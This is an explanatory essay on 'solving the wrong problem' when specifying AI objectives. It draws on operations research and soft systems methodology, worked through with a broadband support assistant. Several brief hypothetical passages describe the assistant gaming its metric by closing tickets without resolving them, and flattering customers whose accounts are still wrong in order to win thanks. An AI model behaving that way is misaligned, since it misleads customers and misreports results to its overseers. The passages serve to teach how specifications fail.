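# Solving the wrong problem when specifying objectives for AI systems

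## What it means to solve the wrong problem

People who build or deploy an AI system have to tell it what to achieve. They may do this with written instructions, a quantity for it to predict, a rule that scores its behaviour in training, or limits on what it may do. Together these make up the system's specification. A system can meet its specification very well and still fail the people it serves, because the specification describes the wrong problem.

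Solving the wrong problem when one should have solved the right one is usually called the error of the third kind, or type III error. The mistake is older than AI. Statisticians were writing about it in the 1950s, and so, later, were researchers in operations research, which applies scientific and mathematical methods to decisions in organisations. *On systemic problem solving and the error of the third kind* (Mitroff and Featheringham, 1974) gave the definition that later writers on management and systems cite, which treats the error as the probability that a problem solver has made this mistake.

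### Where the phrase came from

The "third" comes after two errors that statistics students learn. A type I error is a false positive, where the researcher concludes there is a difference when none exists. A type II error is a false negative, where the researcher misses a real difference. Both are wrong answers to a question somebody has already chosen. Mosteller (1948) proposed a way to decide whether one of several populations has slipped above the rest in *A k-Sample Slippage Test for an Extreme Population*, and noticed a mistake that fits neither description. A researcher might correctly conclude that the populations differ but identify the wrong one as the highest.

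Some statisticians use the term in nearly that sense. *Relevance of the type III error in epidemiological maps* (Heinzl and Waldhoer, 2012) defines a type III error as a statistically significant result that points in the wrong direction. The paper simulates maps of infant mortality in Austria, using a model that pulls each district's figure towards those of its neighbours. Hietzing, a district of Vienna, has markedly lower infant mortality than the districts around it. Under the looser of two decision rules, 49% of the significant results for Hietzing put its mortality above the national level when it was really below. This error is serious, but it does not come from asking the wrong question.

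The wider meaning comes from Kimball's *Errors of the Third Kind in Statistical Consulting* (1957). Kimball, a statistician at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, defined the error as "giving the right answer to the wrong problem", a definition he admitted was almost ludicrous. In one of his cases, a geneticist had exposed some organisms to gamma rays and others to neutrons to find out which made mutations increase faster with dose. The neutron beam carried about 7% gamma contamination, so the geneticist reduced the recorded neutron doses by 7%. The geneticist then took the data to a newly qualified statistician, who fitted a line to each experiment and tested the difference between the slopes.

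The statistician calculated correctly, but the mutations in the neutron group still included those caused by gamma rays. The second slope therefore did not describe the effect of neutrons alone, which was what the geneticist wanted to know. A single question about the "correction" would have revealed this. The proper analysis fitted both experiments at once and split each neutron dose into its gamma and neutron parts.

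Kimball blamed such errors on poor communication. Researchers hold back the full story because they think a statistician will not follow the science or don't want to take up too much time, and statisticians do not press them for it. Luck plays a large part in who finds out. In another of the cases, an engineer discovered the mistake only because a figure fell far outside the range of a printed table. Kimball concluded that the only errors of this kind we know about are the ones somebody corrected, which means nobody can say how common the rest are.

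Mitroff and Featheringham extended the idea from consulting to problem solving in general, though *Dialectical Decision Theory*, a paper in *Management Science*, had already used the phrase for solving the wrong decision problem. They proposed representing one situation in several ways and comparing its value across the representations. The more the value varies, the more a poor choice of representation matters. They showed that the error could itself take the form of a constrained maximization problem.

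This definition sounds more exact than it is. The probability of a type III error does not come from a statistical model of how samples vary, as the probability of a type I error does. *Psychological Assumptions, Experimentation, and Real World Problems* (Mitroff and Bonoma, 1978) explains that the criterion gives a decision maker's degree of belief that one viewpoint is false, assuming the decision maker started out believing another, and that its numbers rest on that person's feelings, attitudes and beliefs. The comparison also covers only the representations that somebody thought to include. The definition is therefore useful for saying what kind of error this is, but it does not provide a way to measure how often a company or laboratory commits it.

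Mitroff and Bonoma are more persuasive on the order in which errors arise. A researcher must choose a theory, the variables, the population and what will count as data before worrying about type I and type II errors. They call the choice of problem strategic and the later work tactical. Adams and Hester (2013), in *Accounting for Errors When Using Systems Approaches*, apply the same point to a sequence of formulation, analysis and solution, in which the chance of overall success falls at each step. If a team has a 30% chance of formulating the wrong problem, its chance of solving the right one is at most 70%, however good its later work is.

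### Problems and messes

Before anyone can optimize, someone has to formulate a problem by turning a practical concern into a defined task. A formulated problem has options the decision maker could take, an objective that ranks the results, and constraints that rule some options out. It also has a boundary, which separates what the decision maker may change or must take into account from what is held fixed or left out. In symbols, the solver chooses an option x from a set X to maximize the objective f(x), subject to the constraints g(x) ≤ b. The choice of what x describes and which effects f counts sets the boundary, which has no symbol of its own.

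The solver searches only over x. However powerful it is, it returns the best x for the f, g and boundary it was given.

For a long time, the people who built such models assumed that clients would arrive with these parts already defined. Russell Ackoff, a co-author of the first textbook in operations research, came to think that clients almost never do. In *The future of operational research is past* (1979), he objected that managers face changing situations in which many problems interact. He called these situations messes, and wrote that "Managers do not solve problems, they manage messes." On this view, a problem is something an analyst extracts from a mess rather than finds ready-made.

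Ackoff argued that breaking a mess into its parts and treating each part alone can leave the whole worse off (Ramage and Shipp, 2020, *Russell Ackoff*). His main example was city life, where health, crime, education, transport and racial tension affect one another. A cruder example was that a Hyundai fitted with a Rolls-Royce engine may not run.

Some evidence from practice suggests that ready-made problems are the exception. *Some Dangerous Misconceptions Concerning Operational Research and Applied Systems Analysis* (Tomlinson, 1979) reports that the operational research group of Britain's National Coal Board reviewed several years of its own work and found that only 15% of its tasks had begun with a clear requirement and ended with an answer to it. Most of the rest involved helping managers understand their situation. The exact figure should not carry much weight, because one organisation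 was classifying its own work, but the group had good reason to present itself as a solver of problems, which would tend to raise the figure.

The problem an analyst extracts also depends on the analyst's trade. *Problem Defining and the Consulting Process* describes how an industrial engineer would trace a company's troubles to the flow of materials or the fit between workers and machines, while other specialists would trace the same troubles to their own subjects. *AI Thinking* (Newman-Griffis, 2024) lists problem formulation among the basic skills that AI experts learn, and explains it as matching an application to a known type of task with established methods. Operations researchers mean something much broader by problem formulation. A developer who starts from the list of known tasks may match the application perfectly to one of them without asking whether the application was a good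 idea.

Peter Checkland reached a position like Ackoff's in a different way. In the late 1960s, a group at Lancaster University set out to apply systems engineering to management by naming a system, stating its objectives, and engineering it to meet them. Checkland (2000), in *Soft Systems Methodology*, recalls that the group kept getting stuck at the start because it was hard to say what the system was and what its objectives were. That difficulty was often the reason people found the situation troubling.

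Checkland gives the example of the European Common Agricultural Policy and says its founding treaty gave it three equally important objectives: raise farm productivity, protect farm jobs and serve consumers as well as possible. Progress on any one of them comes at the expense of the others, so there is no single function f to maximize until somebody decides how to trade them off, which is what the politicians are fighting over.

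The group made the mistake itself when a director of the British Aircraft Corporation asked it how to improve the Concorde project. Its members modelled "a system to carry out the project", and it did not occur to them that Concorde was more than an engineering project. But President de Gaulle was treating the aircraft as a test of Britain's sincerity about joining the Common Market. In hindsight, Checkland thinks a model of Concorde as a political project might have been at least as useful.

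This led to the distinction between hard and soft systems thinking. In hard systems thinking, the analyst assumes that the world contains systems with objectives, and that some of these systems work badly and need better engineering. Checkland and Poulter (2010), in *Soft Systems Methodology*, place classic operations research in this category. In soft systems thinking, the analyst assumes only that some people find a situation unsatisfactory and see it differently from one another, and uses the idea of a "system" to organise the inquiry. In soft systems methodology, which Checkland developed, analysts compare several models of purposeful activity with the real situation before anyone settles on a problem.

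Checkland's evidence is thirty years of projects with no comparison group, and it is not a case against hard methods. Some objectives are well defined from the start, such as Checkland's example of raising the output of a particular chemical plant. Asking an AI system to prove a stated theorem is also a well-defined request, unlike asking it to improve customer support.

### One support assistant, four failures

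Suppose a broadband company changes the layout of its monthly bill, and many customers can no longer work out what they owe or why. They contact support, the queue grows, and some of them cancel. The directors see the queue and the cancellations and commission an AI assistant to answer customers. They tell its developers to cut average handling time, the average number of minutes a contact lasts.

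This is a complete formulation. The options are the replies the assistant can give and the actions it can take on an account. The objective is to reduce handling time, the constraints are a ceiling on refunds and the privacy rules, and the boundary includes the support conversation but not the bill. The assistant cuts the length of a contact from eleven minutes to three, but the company has solved the wrong problem. The bill is as confusing as before, so customers come back the next month with the same question, and the cancellations continue.

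The same assistant can fail in other ways that people easily confuse with solving the wrong problem. Specialists in causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with cause and effect, find it useful to distinguish such failures in their own work. *Interpretational errors in statistical causal inference* (Sarvet, Stensrud and Wen, 2023) divides an analysis into five steps, from choosing the quantity to estimate through to interpreting the estimate. It reserves "type III error" for the first step, where the chosen quantity does not match the scientific question. An investigator who gets that step right can still go wrong at any of the other four, and a mistake at each step needs a different repair.

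The directors could instead have asked for customers' difficulties to be solved, and given the authority to change the bill if necessary. They cannot directly observe whether a difficulty has been solved, so they would count closed tickets. But a ticket also closes when a customer gives up. The company would then have the right problem but the wrong proxy, which is a measurable quantity that stands in for one that people cannot measure directly. This fault in the measure would exist even if honest human staff handled every ticket.

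Suppose the assistant then starts closing tickets without resolving them because this raises the count. This is specification gaming, which means scoring well on the stated objective in a way its designers did not intend. The weak proxy makes gaming possible but is distinct from it, since a company can report a loose measure for years without harm until something optimizes hard against it.

The last failure can occur even when the specification is sound. The company pays reviewers to follow up on every training case, and the assistant earns reward only when the customer's problem has actually been solved. In training, customers whose problems are solved nearly always end by saying thank you, so the assistant learns to seek thanks. Once deployed, it soothes and flatters customers whose accounts are still wrong. Training has produced a mislearned goal, one that differs from the goal the company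 specified.

Solving the wrong problem differs from the other three in that a perfect score on a faithful measure of the objective would still leave the concern unmet. A faithful measure captures exactly what the objective names, with no gap to exploit. The first version of the assistant was meant to reduce handling time, which is easy to measure faithfully. The company chose the wrong problem because customers would still be unable to read the bill even if the assistant reduced handling time as far as possible.

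If the company replaced the count of closed tickets with a faithful measure of difficulties solved, a perfect score would mean that every customer's difficulty was gone and the directors had what they wanted. The problem was therefore well chosen, and the fault lay in the proxy. The same is true of the gaming assistant, which scored well only on the unfaithful measure. The problem was also well chosen for the assistant that pursues thanks, because a perfect score on what the company specified would have satisfied everyone, but the assistant was aiming at something else.

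The test is a thought experiment, so the directors could have run it before anyone wrote code. It does not rule out several failures occurring together, since a company could choose the wrong problem, measure it badly and then have its assistant game the measure. The answer is also not always a clear yes or no, because customers who contact support about a broken router do benefit from a quicker reply. Before anyone can apply the test, someone has to say what the concern is and who has it.

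### Whether there is a right problem at all

That last condition raises a serious objection. Suppose the finance director never cared about confused customers and worried only about the cost of support. Very short contacts would address that worry, so by this test the company solved the right problem. If a customer with an unreadable bill applied the same test, they would find that the company solved the wrong one.

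Soft systems thinkers regard this as normal. The first principle of the soft approach in the Open University's *Systems methodologies for managing change* is that a problem does not exist apart from the people who perceive it. Checkland and Poulter give the example of prisons, which one person sees as punishment and another as rehabilitation. They avoid the word "problem" because it suggests a solution that would make the trouble disappear for good. Even Mitroff and Bonoma, who need the idea of a right problem for their definition, begin their method without assuming that any viewpoint is right or wrong. If they are correct to do so, the meaning of "the right problem" is open to question.

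The objection is weaker than it seems in cases like Kimball's. The geneticist was the only person asking and had one question, which was about pure neutrons. The first analysis answered a different question, and nobody who understood what the 7% correction had done would have defended it. We can call that an error without a theory of problems existing "out there".

When several people are involved, a similar standard is whether those affected by a formulation would endorse it once they saw its consequences. This standard accepts that problems depend on who is looking, but it still allows a formulation to be wrong, because people often misjudge what they would endorse. The finance director approved of shorter contacts, but would probably want the bill fixed after seeing that lost subscriptions had cost more than the assistant saved. Checkland and Poulter look for something close to this, which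 they call an accommodation, meaning a version of the changed situation that people with conflicting worldviews could all live with.

The standard doesn't settle who counts as affected, and the company's directors may not think to include customers who have already left. People applying it must also judge consequences that have not happened yet. Mitroff and Silvers (2009) argue in *Dirty Rotten Strategies* that nobody can ever be certain of having picked the wrong problem, but that some signals should raise suspicion.

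People sometimes disagree even when they know all the consequences. Farmers and shoppers could foresee every effect of a farm policy and still want different things from it. No formulation of the problem would then win everyone's endorsement, and anyone who says the policy solves the wrong problem has to specify for whom it is wrong.

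## Examining the situation before naming a problem

The broadband company's finance director, support agents and customers would each give a different account of what the assistant is for. Soft systems methodology (SSM) lets people set out these accounts before a developer turns one into an objective. Checkland and Poulter divide it into four activities: finding out about the situation, modelling purposeful activity, using the models to question what really happens, and agreeing on action. They warn against treating these as a fixed sequence, because people usually have to go back and find out more after discussing a model.

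The central idea is the worldview, the assumptions through which someone interprets a situation, often without noticing. A finance director may see customer support as overhead, while a support agent who explains the same line of the bill forty times a day may see it as the department that deals with mistakes made elsewhere in the company.

### Finding out about the situation

Users of SSM usually begin with a rich picture, a freehand drawing of the people, departments, processes and disputes in a situation. Checkland and Poulter think a drawing shows relationships better than prose. In their example, a head teacher has to decide who should provide school meals. The county's catering service holds the contract, and an employee who is leaving to start a business wants to take it over. Parents want more nutritious food at the same price, while pupils want burgers and chips. The chairman of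 the governors, who runs a catering company, is urging the school to provide the meals itself. The head can draw all this on one sheet, show it to the people involved and ask them what is wrong or missing.

Hindle's *Introduction to Soft Systems Methodology* describes drawing sessions of one to three hours, in groups of up to four, on the largest sheet of paper available. Hindle gives no instructions on how to draw, because the picture matters less than the conversation and the list of issues the group writes down at the end. Groups should also avoid assuming at this stage what "the problem" is. Even people who have worked together for years often discover that they see the situation quite differently.

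A drawing of the broadband company might show customers confused by the new bill, agents answering their questions, the finance director watching how long the contacts take, a billing team that never hears a call, and former customers walking off the page. When the directors asked for shorter contacts, they didn't mention the billing team or the customers who had left.

Alongside the picture, analysts carry out three inquiries. The first, Analysis One, concerns the study itself. Analysts identify the client, who caused the study to happen, and the practitioners, who carry it out. They then list the issue owners, meaning everyone they could regard as having a stake in the situation. Here the directors are the client, the developers are the practitioners, and the issue owners include both groups, the agents, the billing team, and current and former customers. Analysts use the list to find worldviews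 worth modelling.

Analysis Two concerns culture. Analysts record the roles people hold, the behaviour others expect in each role, and the standards they judge it by. If agents admire colleagues who finish calls quickly, someone who stays on the line to sort out a bill will look slow, which an organisation chart won't show. Checkland and Poulter advise analysts to keep a file of such observations and date every entry, whether it comes from a meeting or a drink after work.

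Analysis Three concerns power. Analysts look for whatever gives people influence and for how they gain, use and protect it. During one study, when two managers at a consultancy began to disagree, one pointed out that the other was "NKT", short for "never knew Tom". Tom was the firm's late founder. The analysts concluded that only changes backed by people who had known Tom were likely to happen. At the broadband company, whoever approves the bill template may have the power to block a change.

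### Three root definitions for one assistant

After finding out about the situation, analysts write root definitions. Each one describes a purposeful activity from a single declared worldview, using the formula "do P, by Q, in order to help achieve R". It therefore covers what the activity is, how people do it, and why. Three people at the broadband company could define the assistant's work like this:

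- Cutting cost: a system, owned by the finance director, to lower the cost of answering customers, by having an AI assistant handle routine contacts, in order to protect the company's profit.
- Solving troubles: a system, owned by the head of customer service, to clear up customers' troubles with their service and bills, by having an AI assistant diagnose each one and put it right, in order to keep customers.
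- Learning about faults: a system, owned by the head of products, to learn which faults in the company's products and bills cause customers' troubles, by having an AI assistant trace each contact to its source, in order to remove the faults.

Analysts check each definition with the mnemonic CATWOE. Customers are the people who benefit or suffer from the activity. Actors are the people who carry it out, so the assistant is part of the "how" rather than an actor. The transformation changes something from one state to another, and the worldview is the belief that makes this worth doing. Owners are the people who could stop or change the activity. The environment is whatever has to be taken as given.

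| | Cutting cost | Solving troubles | Learning about faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | Shareholders gain; people with difficult questions may lose | People who contact support | Product and billing teams; future customers |
| Actors | Support staff and developers | Support staff and developers | Support staff, developers and product analysts |
| Transformation | Contacts that are expensive to answer become cheap to answer | Customers with a trouble become customers without it | Contacts with an unknown cause become contacts with a known cause |
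| Worldview | Support is an overhead | Someone who contacts support is stuck, and the company owes them a remedy | A contact is a symptom of a fault the company could remove |
| Owner | Finance director | Head of customer service | Head of products |
| Environment | Bill layout, privacy rules, refund ceiling | Bill layout, privacy rules, refund ceiling | Privacy rules, customers' patience with questions |
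| Objective for the assistant | Fewest minutes per contact | Most troubles gone by the next bill | Most contacts traced to the right cause |

Suppose the developers try three versions of the assistant on 1,000 contacts each. A brisk version averages 3 minutes a contact, clears up 400 troubles and correctly identifies the cause of 100 contacts. A thorough version averages 9 minutes, clears up 800 troubles and identifies the cause of 500 contacts. An inquisitive version averages 11 minutes because it asks more questions, clears up 700 troubles and identifies the cause of 900 contacts. The cost objective selects the brisk version, the troubles objective selects the thorough one, and the faults objective selects the inquisitive one.

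The choice of worldview also changes what falls inside the system's boundary. Under the cost and troubles definitions, the bill's layout is part of the environment, so the assistant has to work around it, whereas under the faults definition it is one of the things being investigated. The faults definition also cuts across departments. Checkland and Poulter recommend including some definitions like this, because models that follow the organisation chart leave it unquestioned.

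They also require that the "how" be a believable way to achieve the "what". The faults definition is weak here because the assistant has nothing to trace when customers cancel without contacting support. A person who called fifty former customers might learn more.

Developers who receive only the bottom row of the table do not see the reasons for it. Harrison, Carlin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Formalising Stakeholder Context using SysML v2*, propose recording those reasons in SysML v2, a formal language engineers use to describe systems. The transformation becomes a use case, the environment becomes a set of constraints, and the worldview stays attached as a stated rationale. An engineer could then trace a requirement back to the person whose belief led to it. They expect this to reduce misinterpretation but have yet to test it with a range of stakeholders.

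### From a model to a change people can live with

Analysts next turn each root definition into an activity model, a handful of activities joined by arrows that show how they depend on each other. For the troubles definition, someone has to learn what is wrong, find the cause, choose a permitted remedy, apply it, and check after the next bill that the trouble has gone. Someone also has to pass causes the assistant cannot fix to others. Further activities monitor the rest and correct them when necessary. The model should reflect every phrase in the definition and include only activities that can be traced back to it.

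Analysts also decide how they would judge whether the activity produces the intended result (efficacy), whether it does so with the least use of resources (efficiency), and whether that result serves the longer-term aim (effectiveness). In Checkland and Poulter's example, a drug that removes a headache is efficacious, but it is inefficient if it costs too much and ineffective if the headache was a sign of a more serious illness.

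An assistant that explains an unreadable bill every month is like the headache drug. It is efficacious each time, but customers may still tire of asking and leave. Average handling time measures only efficiency, yet the directors had originally made it the whole objective without saying what the time spent with customers was meant to achieve.

The group then compares the model with the real situation. For each activity in the model, people ask whether anyone does it, who does it and how, and who else could. Some groups fill in a grid of activities and questions, while others hang the models on the wall and refer to them as they talk. The model expresses only one worldview, so it is not an ideal that the company has failed to reach. Where it differs from the real situation, people ask whether they want the situation to be more or less like the model.

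At the broadband company, the group might find that nobody contacts customers after the next bill and that agents have no way to report a confusing line to the billing team. Questions about measures are harder, and Checkland and Poulter report that groups generally struggle to say what would show that an activity is efficacious, efficient or effective. AI developers need that answer before they can train anything. If the group cannot supply it, the developers should be suspicious of any target it has already given them.

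The discussion should lead to an accommodation rather than full consensus, which Checkland and Poulter think is rare except on matters nobody feels strongly about. During the British coal strikes of the 1970s, the two sides continued to disagree about pay, but neither was willing to lose the mines, so members of the miners' union still went down every pit each day to keep the pumps running.

The broadband company might agree to resolve as many troubles as possible within a monthly limit on support spending, with the assistant asking one question per contact about the cause. The objective f then comes from the definition based on troubles, and the finance director's concern becomes one of the constraints g(x) ≤ b. Under this compromise, the finance director accepts somewhat longer contacts, and the head of products settles for less data.

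This change also has to be feasible for these particular people. If the billing manager can refuse to act on the reports, someone has to persuade the manager first. Checkland and Poulter met the same obstacle in British hospitals in the early 1970s, where no change went ahead without senior doctors' support.

### When another method fits better

SSM is most useful when people disagree about what an activity is for. SODA (strategic options development and analysis), developed by Colin Eden and colleagues, fits better when they mainly disagree about what causes what. An analyst interviews each person separately and draws a cognitive map of their reasoning. The map consists of short phrases, often paired with a contrast, such as "understands the bill rather than gives up on it". Arrows run from causes or actions to their consequences, and then to goals. The analyst then merges the maps, and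 the group looks for loops, phrases with many arrows, and goals that different people reach by different routes. The company should choose SODA if one director blames cancellations on the queue, another blames the bill and a third blames a rival's prices.

The strategic choice approach, associated with John Friend and Allen Hickling, is for groups that face several connected decisions and cannot wait to resolve every uncertainty. The company might have to decide whether to keep the new bill or restore the old one, whether to require human approval for refunds or issue them automatically, and whether to have no assistant, one that only answers questions, or one that can also change accounts. These choices give 12 combinations. If automatic refunds require an assistant that can change accounts, only eight are possible.

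The group compares these and sorts its doubts by the response they need: research for doubts about the facts, guidance on policy for doubts about values, and coordination for doubts about other people's decisions. Finally, it decides what to do now, what to find out, what to postpone and what to do if things go wrong. For example, the company could restore the old bill this month and wait to decide on automatic refunds until it has tried the assistant.

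All of these methods depend on who takes part. Werner Ulrich's critical systems heuristics addresses this with twelve boundary questions about whose interests a plan serves, who controls it, whose knowledge counts and what makes it legitimate. People answer each question twice, once for how things are and once for how they should be. The questions about legitimacy concern people who are affected by the plan but have no part in making it. They cover who speaks for these people and what chance they have to challenge the planners' assumptions.

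CATWOE includes victims under "customers", but the participants decide whom to list there. To answer Ulrich's questions, they must also justify who takes part in the discussion. The directors might admit that nobody speaks for former customers or for people who cannot use a chat window, and that somebody should.

### How AI researchers have adapted these methods

The adaptations in AI have concentrated on participation. In *Participatory Problem Formulation for Fairer Machine Learning Through Community Based System Dynamics*, Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2020) proposed that the people an AI system will affect should help work out the causes of the problem it addresses. Their example is an algorithm widely used in American health care to choose which patients should receive extra help. It predicted spending as a stand-in for medical need. African American patients had spent less than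 other patients with the same needs, partly because they had less access to care, so the algorithm tended to overlook them.

Martin and colleagues trace the mistake to a causal assumption that sicker people spend more on care, whatever their background. They think a workshop with African American participants would probably have prevented it. That is plausible, but nobody held such a workshop, and researchers exposed the bias by studying the algorithm.

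In community-based system dynamics, participants draw a causal loop diagram with an arrow for each causal link they believe exists. A plus sign on an arrow means the two quantities move in the same direction, and a minus sign means they move in opposite directions. In the paper's lending example, payments raise a group's average credit score and defaults lower it. A higher score brings the group more loans, so past lending affects the score lenders use to judge the group later.

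Participants can then make the diagram precise enough to simulate. The number of borrowers B in a given year follows from the year before:

B(t+1) = B(t) + people receiving loans − people paying off loans − people defaulting

In the drawing, each flow of people begins or ends in a cloud, which marks the edge of the model. People who default go into a cloud and have no further effect on the model. Because the drawing has a symbol for the model's boundary, which an ordinary objective function lacks, a participant can point to the cloud and ask what happens to the people who go into it.

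Support agents could use the same technique to draw a loop for the broadband company. Shorter contacts leave more bills unexplained, so more customers come back. The queue grows, and managers push for even shorter contacts. Seeing this loop would have given the company a reason to hesitate before making handling time the objective.

Participants offer these diagrams as theories of how the world works, unlike the models in SSM. That makes the diagrams easier to test against data, but people may also forget that a diagram reflects the views of whoever drew it. The method's main safeguard is to teach communities to build and criticise models themselves, rather than only supply information. *Extending the Machine Learning Abstraction Boundary* (2020) applies this approach to fairness and argues that the people affected should be able to negotiate what "fairness" means in their own setting. Kuhlberg,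 Headen and colleagues (2020), in *Advancing Community Engaged Approaches to Identifying Structural Drivers of Racial Bias*, describe a group that took up the method and met monthly after a workshop in January 2019 to explore racial bias in health diagnostic algorithms.

The notation of system dynamics diagrams is an obstacle for newcomers. In *SYMBIOSIS*, Sethi, Martin and Klu (2025) present a platform that combines a searchable library of system dynamics models with an AI assistant that translates diagrams into plain language and back. They prompted Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to read an image of a causal loop diagram and list its variables, arrows, signs and loops. A separate classifier labels research papers by United Nations Sustainable Development Goal. About 86% of the labels it assigns are correct, and it assigns about 67% of the labels it should.

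Those figures measure how well the library organizes its papers, not whether anyone formulates a better problem by using it. The platform also makes it easier for a developer to study a community's troubles without meeting anyone in it. That is a reasonable way to prepare for a workshop, but developers could easily do it instead of holding one.

*The Situate AI Guidebook* is closer to SSM in purpose. It is meant to help public agencies decide whether to build a proposed AI tool at all. Kawakami, Coston and colleagues (2024) designed it with 32 people from four American public agencies and three community advocacy groups. Of its 132 questions, 52 concern goals and intended use, and the rest cover social and legal matters, data and modelling, and governance.

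A facilitator chooses the topics and invites the participants. The participants pick questions and discuss them while the facilitator records disagreements. The facilitator then writes a report with a recommendation and the main arguments against it, and the agency publishes the report for comment. The researchers first planned to require consensus on the recommendation, but participants told them this was impractical and unnecessary. They said the aim should be to understand disagreements between colleagues, since nobody could expect to resolve them all.

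For one of the questions, the group imagines that the tool improves its target outcome perfectly, then says what new problems this might cause elsewhere. This resembles the test of a perfect score on a faithful measure, and one participant's experience shows why an agency might need it. Leaders had asked for a model "to find fraud where there wasn't already suspicion of fraud". The developer struggled to tell what issue the leaders wanted to solve, and realised that the model would send investigators more cases than they could handle.

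One advantage of the guidebook is that it comes before the decision to build, whereas most toolkits for responsible AI assume that decision has been made. However, the people who suggested the questions also judged them important, and Kawakami and colleagues say only use in practice will show whether the guidebook works. This version is for agency staff, although community advocates helped design it and wanted to join the discussions. *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (2022) recommends that AI ethics toolkits do more to support work with people from non-technical backgrounds.

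### When preferences are not yet settled

*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) criticises value alignment, the effort to build systems that learn and act on human values. An AI researcher might hope to use such a system to learn what people want instead of holding these meetings. In Stuart Russell's version of value alignment, a machine aims only to satisfy human preferences, starts out uncertain about them, and learns about them from human behaviour. Dobbe and colleagues object that this wrongly assumes an exact description of people's preferences already exists or is there for a machine to discover.

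Dobbe and colleagues distinguish normative uncertainty, where a standard exists but the system lacks information about it, from normative indeterminacy, where people have not yet formed a standard. The contrast comes from a philosophical dispute about vagueness. If someone removes a heap of sand one grain at a time, some philosophers believe there is an exact grain at which it stops being a heap, even if nobody knows which. Dobbe and colleagues think preference learning treats values the same way, as if people already had an exact standard that enough observation would eventually reveal.

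The broadband company fits this description. Each director has a fairly clear preference about how to trade minutes against solved troubles, but the company has none until the directors meet and work one out. A system that watched the directors for a year before that meeting would learn three preferences but still need a rule for combining them, which the directors have not yet chosen.

A defender of preference learning could fairly reply that such systems do not need fixed preferences, since they could wait for the meeting and learn from its result, or treat the result as uncertain. But people would still have to hold the meeting and decide who attends, because the learning method does neither. The objection does not apply when everyone already agrees on the purpose.

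Dobbe and colleagues want developers to give people channels to dissent from a specification throughout a system's life, and to keep open the option of not building the system if dissent persists. They acknowledge a conflict between including enough people to make a decision legitimate and reaching a decision at all. Their framework has no formula for balancing the two, so a developer who cuts consultation short can still claim to be following it.

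### How the examination goes wrong

Analysts under time pressure may interview people and then draw the rich picture alone. Harrison and colleagues note that interviews can gather more information than a group drawing session but may miss important insights. If the questions are too open, the important points may never come up, and if they are too narrow, the interviewer's bias shapes the answers. Analysts may also misread what people meant or invent context. Harrison and colleagues still recommend individual interviews, but want analysts to draw a separate picture for each person and take it back to them for correction. That catches misreadings, but the people interviewed don't get the chance to be surprised by one another, which Hindle values in group sessions.

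The sponsor's worldview is harder to notice because the project's terms already assume it. Checkland and Poulter recall a senior manager at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, saying that its analysts serve a decision maker who legitimately holds power. In the terms of Analysis One, this treats the client as the only issue owner. A developer who accepts "reduce handling time" as the brief does the same, probably without noticing. The cost definition would look like one opinion among three if it were shown beside the other two, but on its own it looks like a description of the job.

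A sponsor's formulation of the problem can also go unexamined when people outside the leadership do object. In the agencies that Kawakami and colleagues studied, leaders and developers had taken frontline workers' concerns about AI as a sign that the workers did not understand the tool. This interpretation protects the formulation because it treats any objection as a need for training. Some frontline workers wanted to meet among themselves first and bring their concerns to the wider group in writing. One thought attendance should be compulsory, so that the discussion did not depend on who volunteered.

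Consultation can also reach the wrong people or come too late. An agency leader told Kawakami and colleagues that the agency used to say the community was informing its work, but then realised that the people it consulted were not necessarily the people its decisions affected. A community advocate described agencies that put off involving the community until the tool existed.

Even the right people may describe what they already do. Checkland and Poulter worked with a distribution manager who kept modelling the department's existing routines when the task was to model a root definition. They describe the result as "comparing X with X". Hindle recommends that beginners first model current arrangements, but then has them model alternatives. AI developers can easily repeat the manager's mistake by building a specification from records of past work. If the broadband company's developers derive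 the assistant's tasks from old support transcripts, they will find many agents explaining the bill but none changing it.

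## Finding the objectives people leave out

Developers can ask people what they want instead of copying past work. But people leave out many of their own objectives, including some they care about most, even after thinking for a week. These gaps are dangerous in an objective function because an optimizer can sacrifice whatever the function omits without lowering its score.

### From complaints to ends

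The decision analyst Ralph Keeney developed value-focused thinking, a procedure for finding objectives. In "Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking" (*MIT Sloan Management Review*), he objects that people usually start from the available options and only then ask how to judge them. He argues that people should start with what they care about, since options matter only as ways of getting it.

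An analyst first asks people to describe an ideal outcome, complain about the present situation, and name the consequences they hope for or fear. Complaints are especially useful because managers who hesitate to state a goal will talk freely about what is going wrong. Eden and Ackermann (2013), in *Problem structuring*, point out that something is an issue only if it gets in the way of what people want.

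They also advise analysts to look for "negative goals", outcomes people want to avoid. A marketing department whose staff are close to exhaustion has the goal of avoiding burnout, even if it would not think to list that among its marketing goals. Published goals are less reliable because managers may act on different ones. The broadband company might promise in its strategy to delight customers while its directors discuss only the queue.

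The analyst then rewrites each item as a verb and an object, such as "reduce waiting time", and keeps asking why it matters until the person replies that it simply does. They have then reached a fundamental objective, which is an end in itself for the decision at hand. A means objective matters only because it helps to achieve something else. The same wording can describe either. In an example from *Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008), "increase my knowledge" is a means for someone who takes a course to get a pay rise, but an end for someone who enjoys knowing the subject.

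The broadband directors' request for shorter contacts might produce this chain:

shorten contacts → clear the queue → answer customers sooner → let customers find out what they owe

Each arrow is a belief about cause and effect, and repeat contacts would make the first one false. The directors treated the first item as a goal in itself, so they never examined that belief. They also considered only ways of handling contacts. If they had started from the last item, they could have considered redesigning the bill.

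Asking why an objective matters can only uncover objectives connected to one that somebody has already named. Keeney notes that people who develop air pollution standards usually concentrate on parts per million of each pollutant, although stakeholders also care about health, visibility and jobs. An analyst who asks why parts per million matter will probably hear about health but may never hear about jobs, so the analyst needs to start with many complaints and wishes.

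The questions can also go too far. The support team could trace everything back to the company's profit, but would then have to consider prices and the network as well. According to a summary of Keeney's book *Value-Focused Thinking*, the options under consideration should include every action the decision maker could take to affect the fundamental objective. The support team should therefore stop at an end it can pursue with the options it controls, even though that end may be only a means for the board.

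Finally, the analyst checks that the list is complete and that it counts nothing twice. Suppose the company scores two versions of its assistant from 0 to 1 on each objective. The thorough version gets 0.8 for solving problems and 0.4 for low cost, and the brisk version gets 0.4 and 0.9. With equal weights, the brisk version scores higher overall, at 0.65 compared with 0.60.

Someone then adds "few repeat contacts", on which the thorough version scores 0.8 and the other scores 0.4. With three equal weights, the thorough version wins by 0.67 to 0.57, although nobody has changed their mind about what matters. Repeat contacts matter only because they cost money and suggest unsolved problems, and both concerns were already on the list.

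For this reason, only fundamental objectives belong in the formula. The means objectives are still worth keeping, because they suggest options.

### How much people miss

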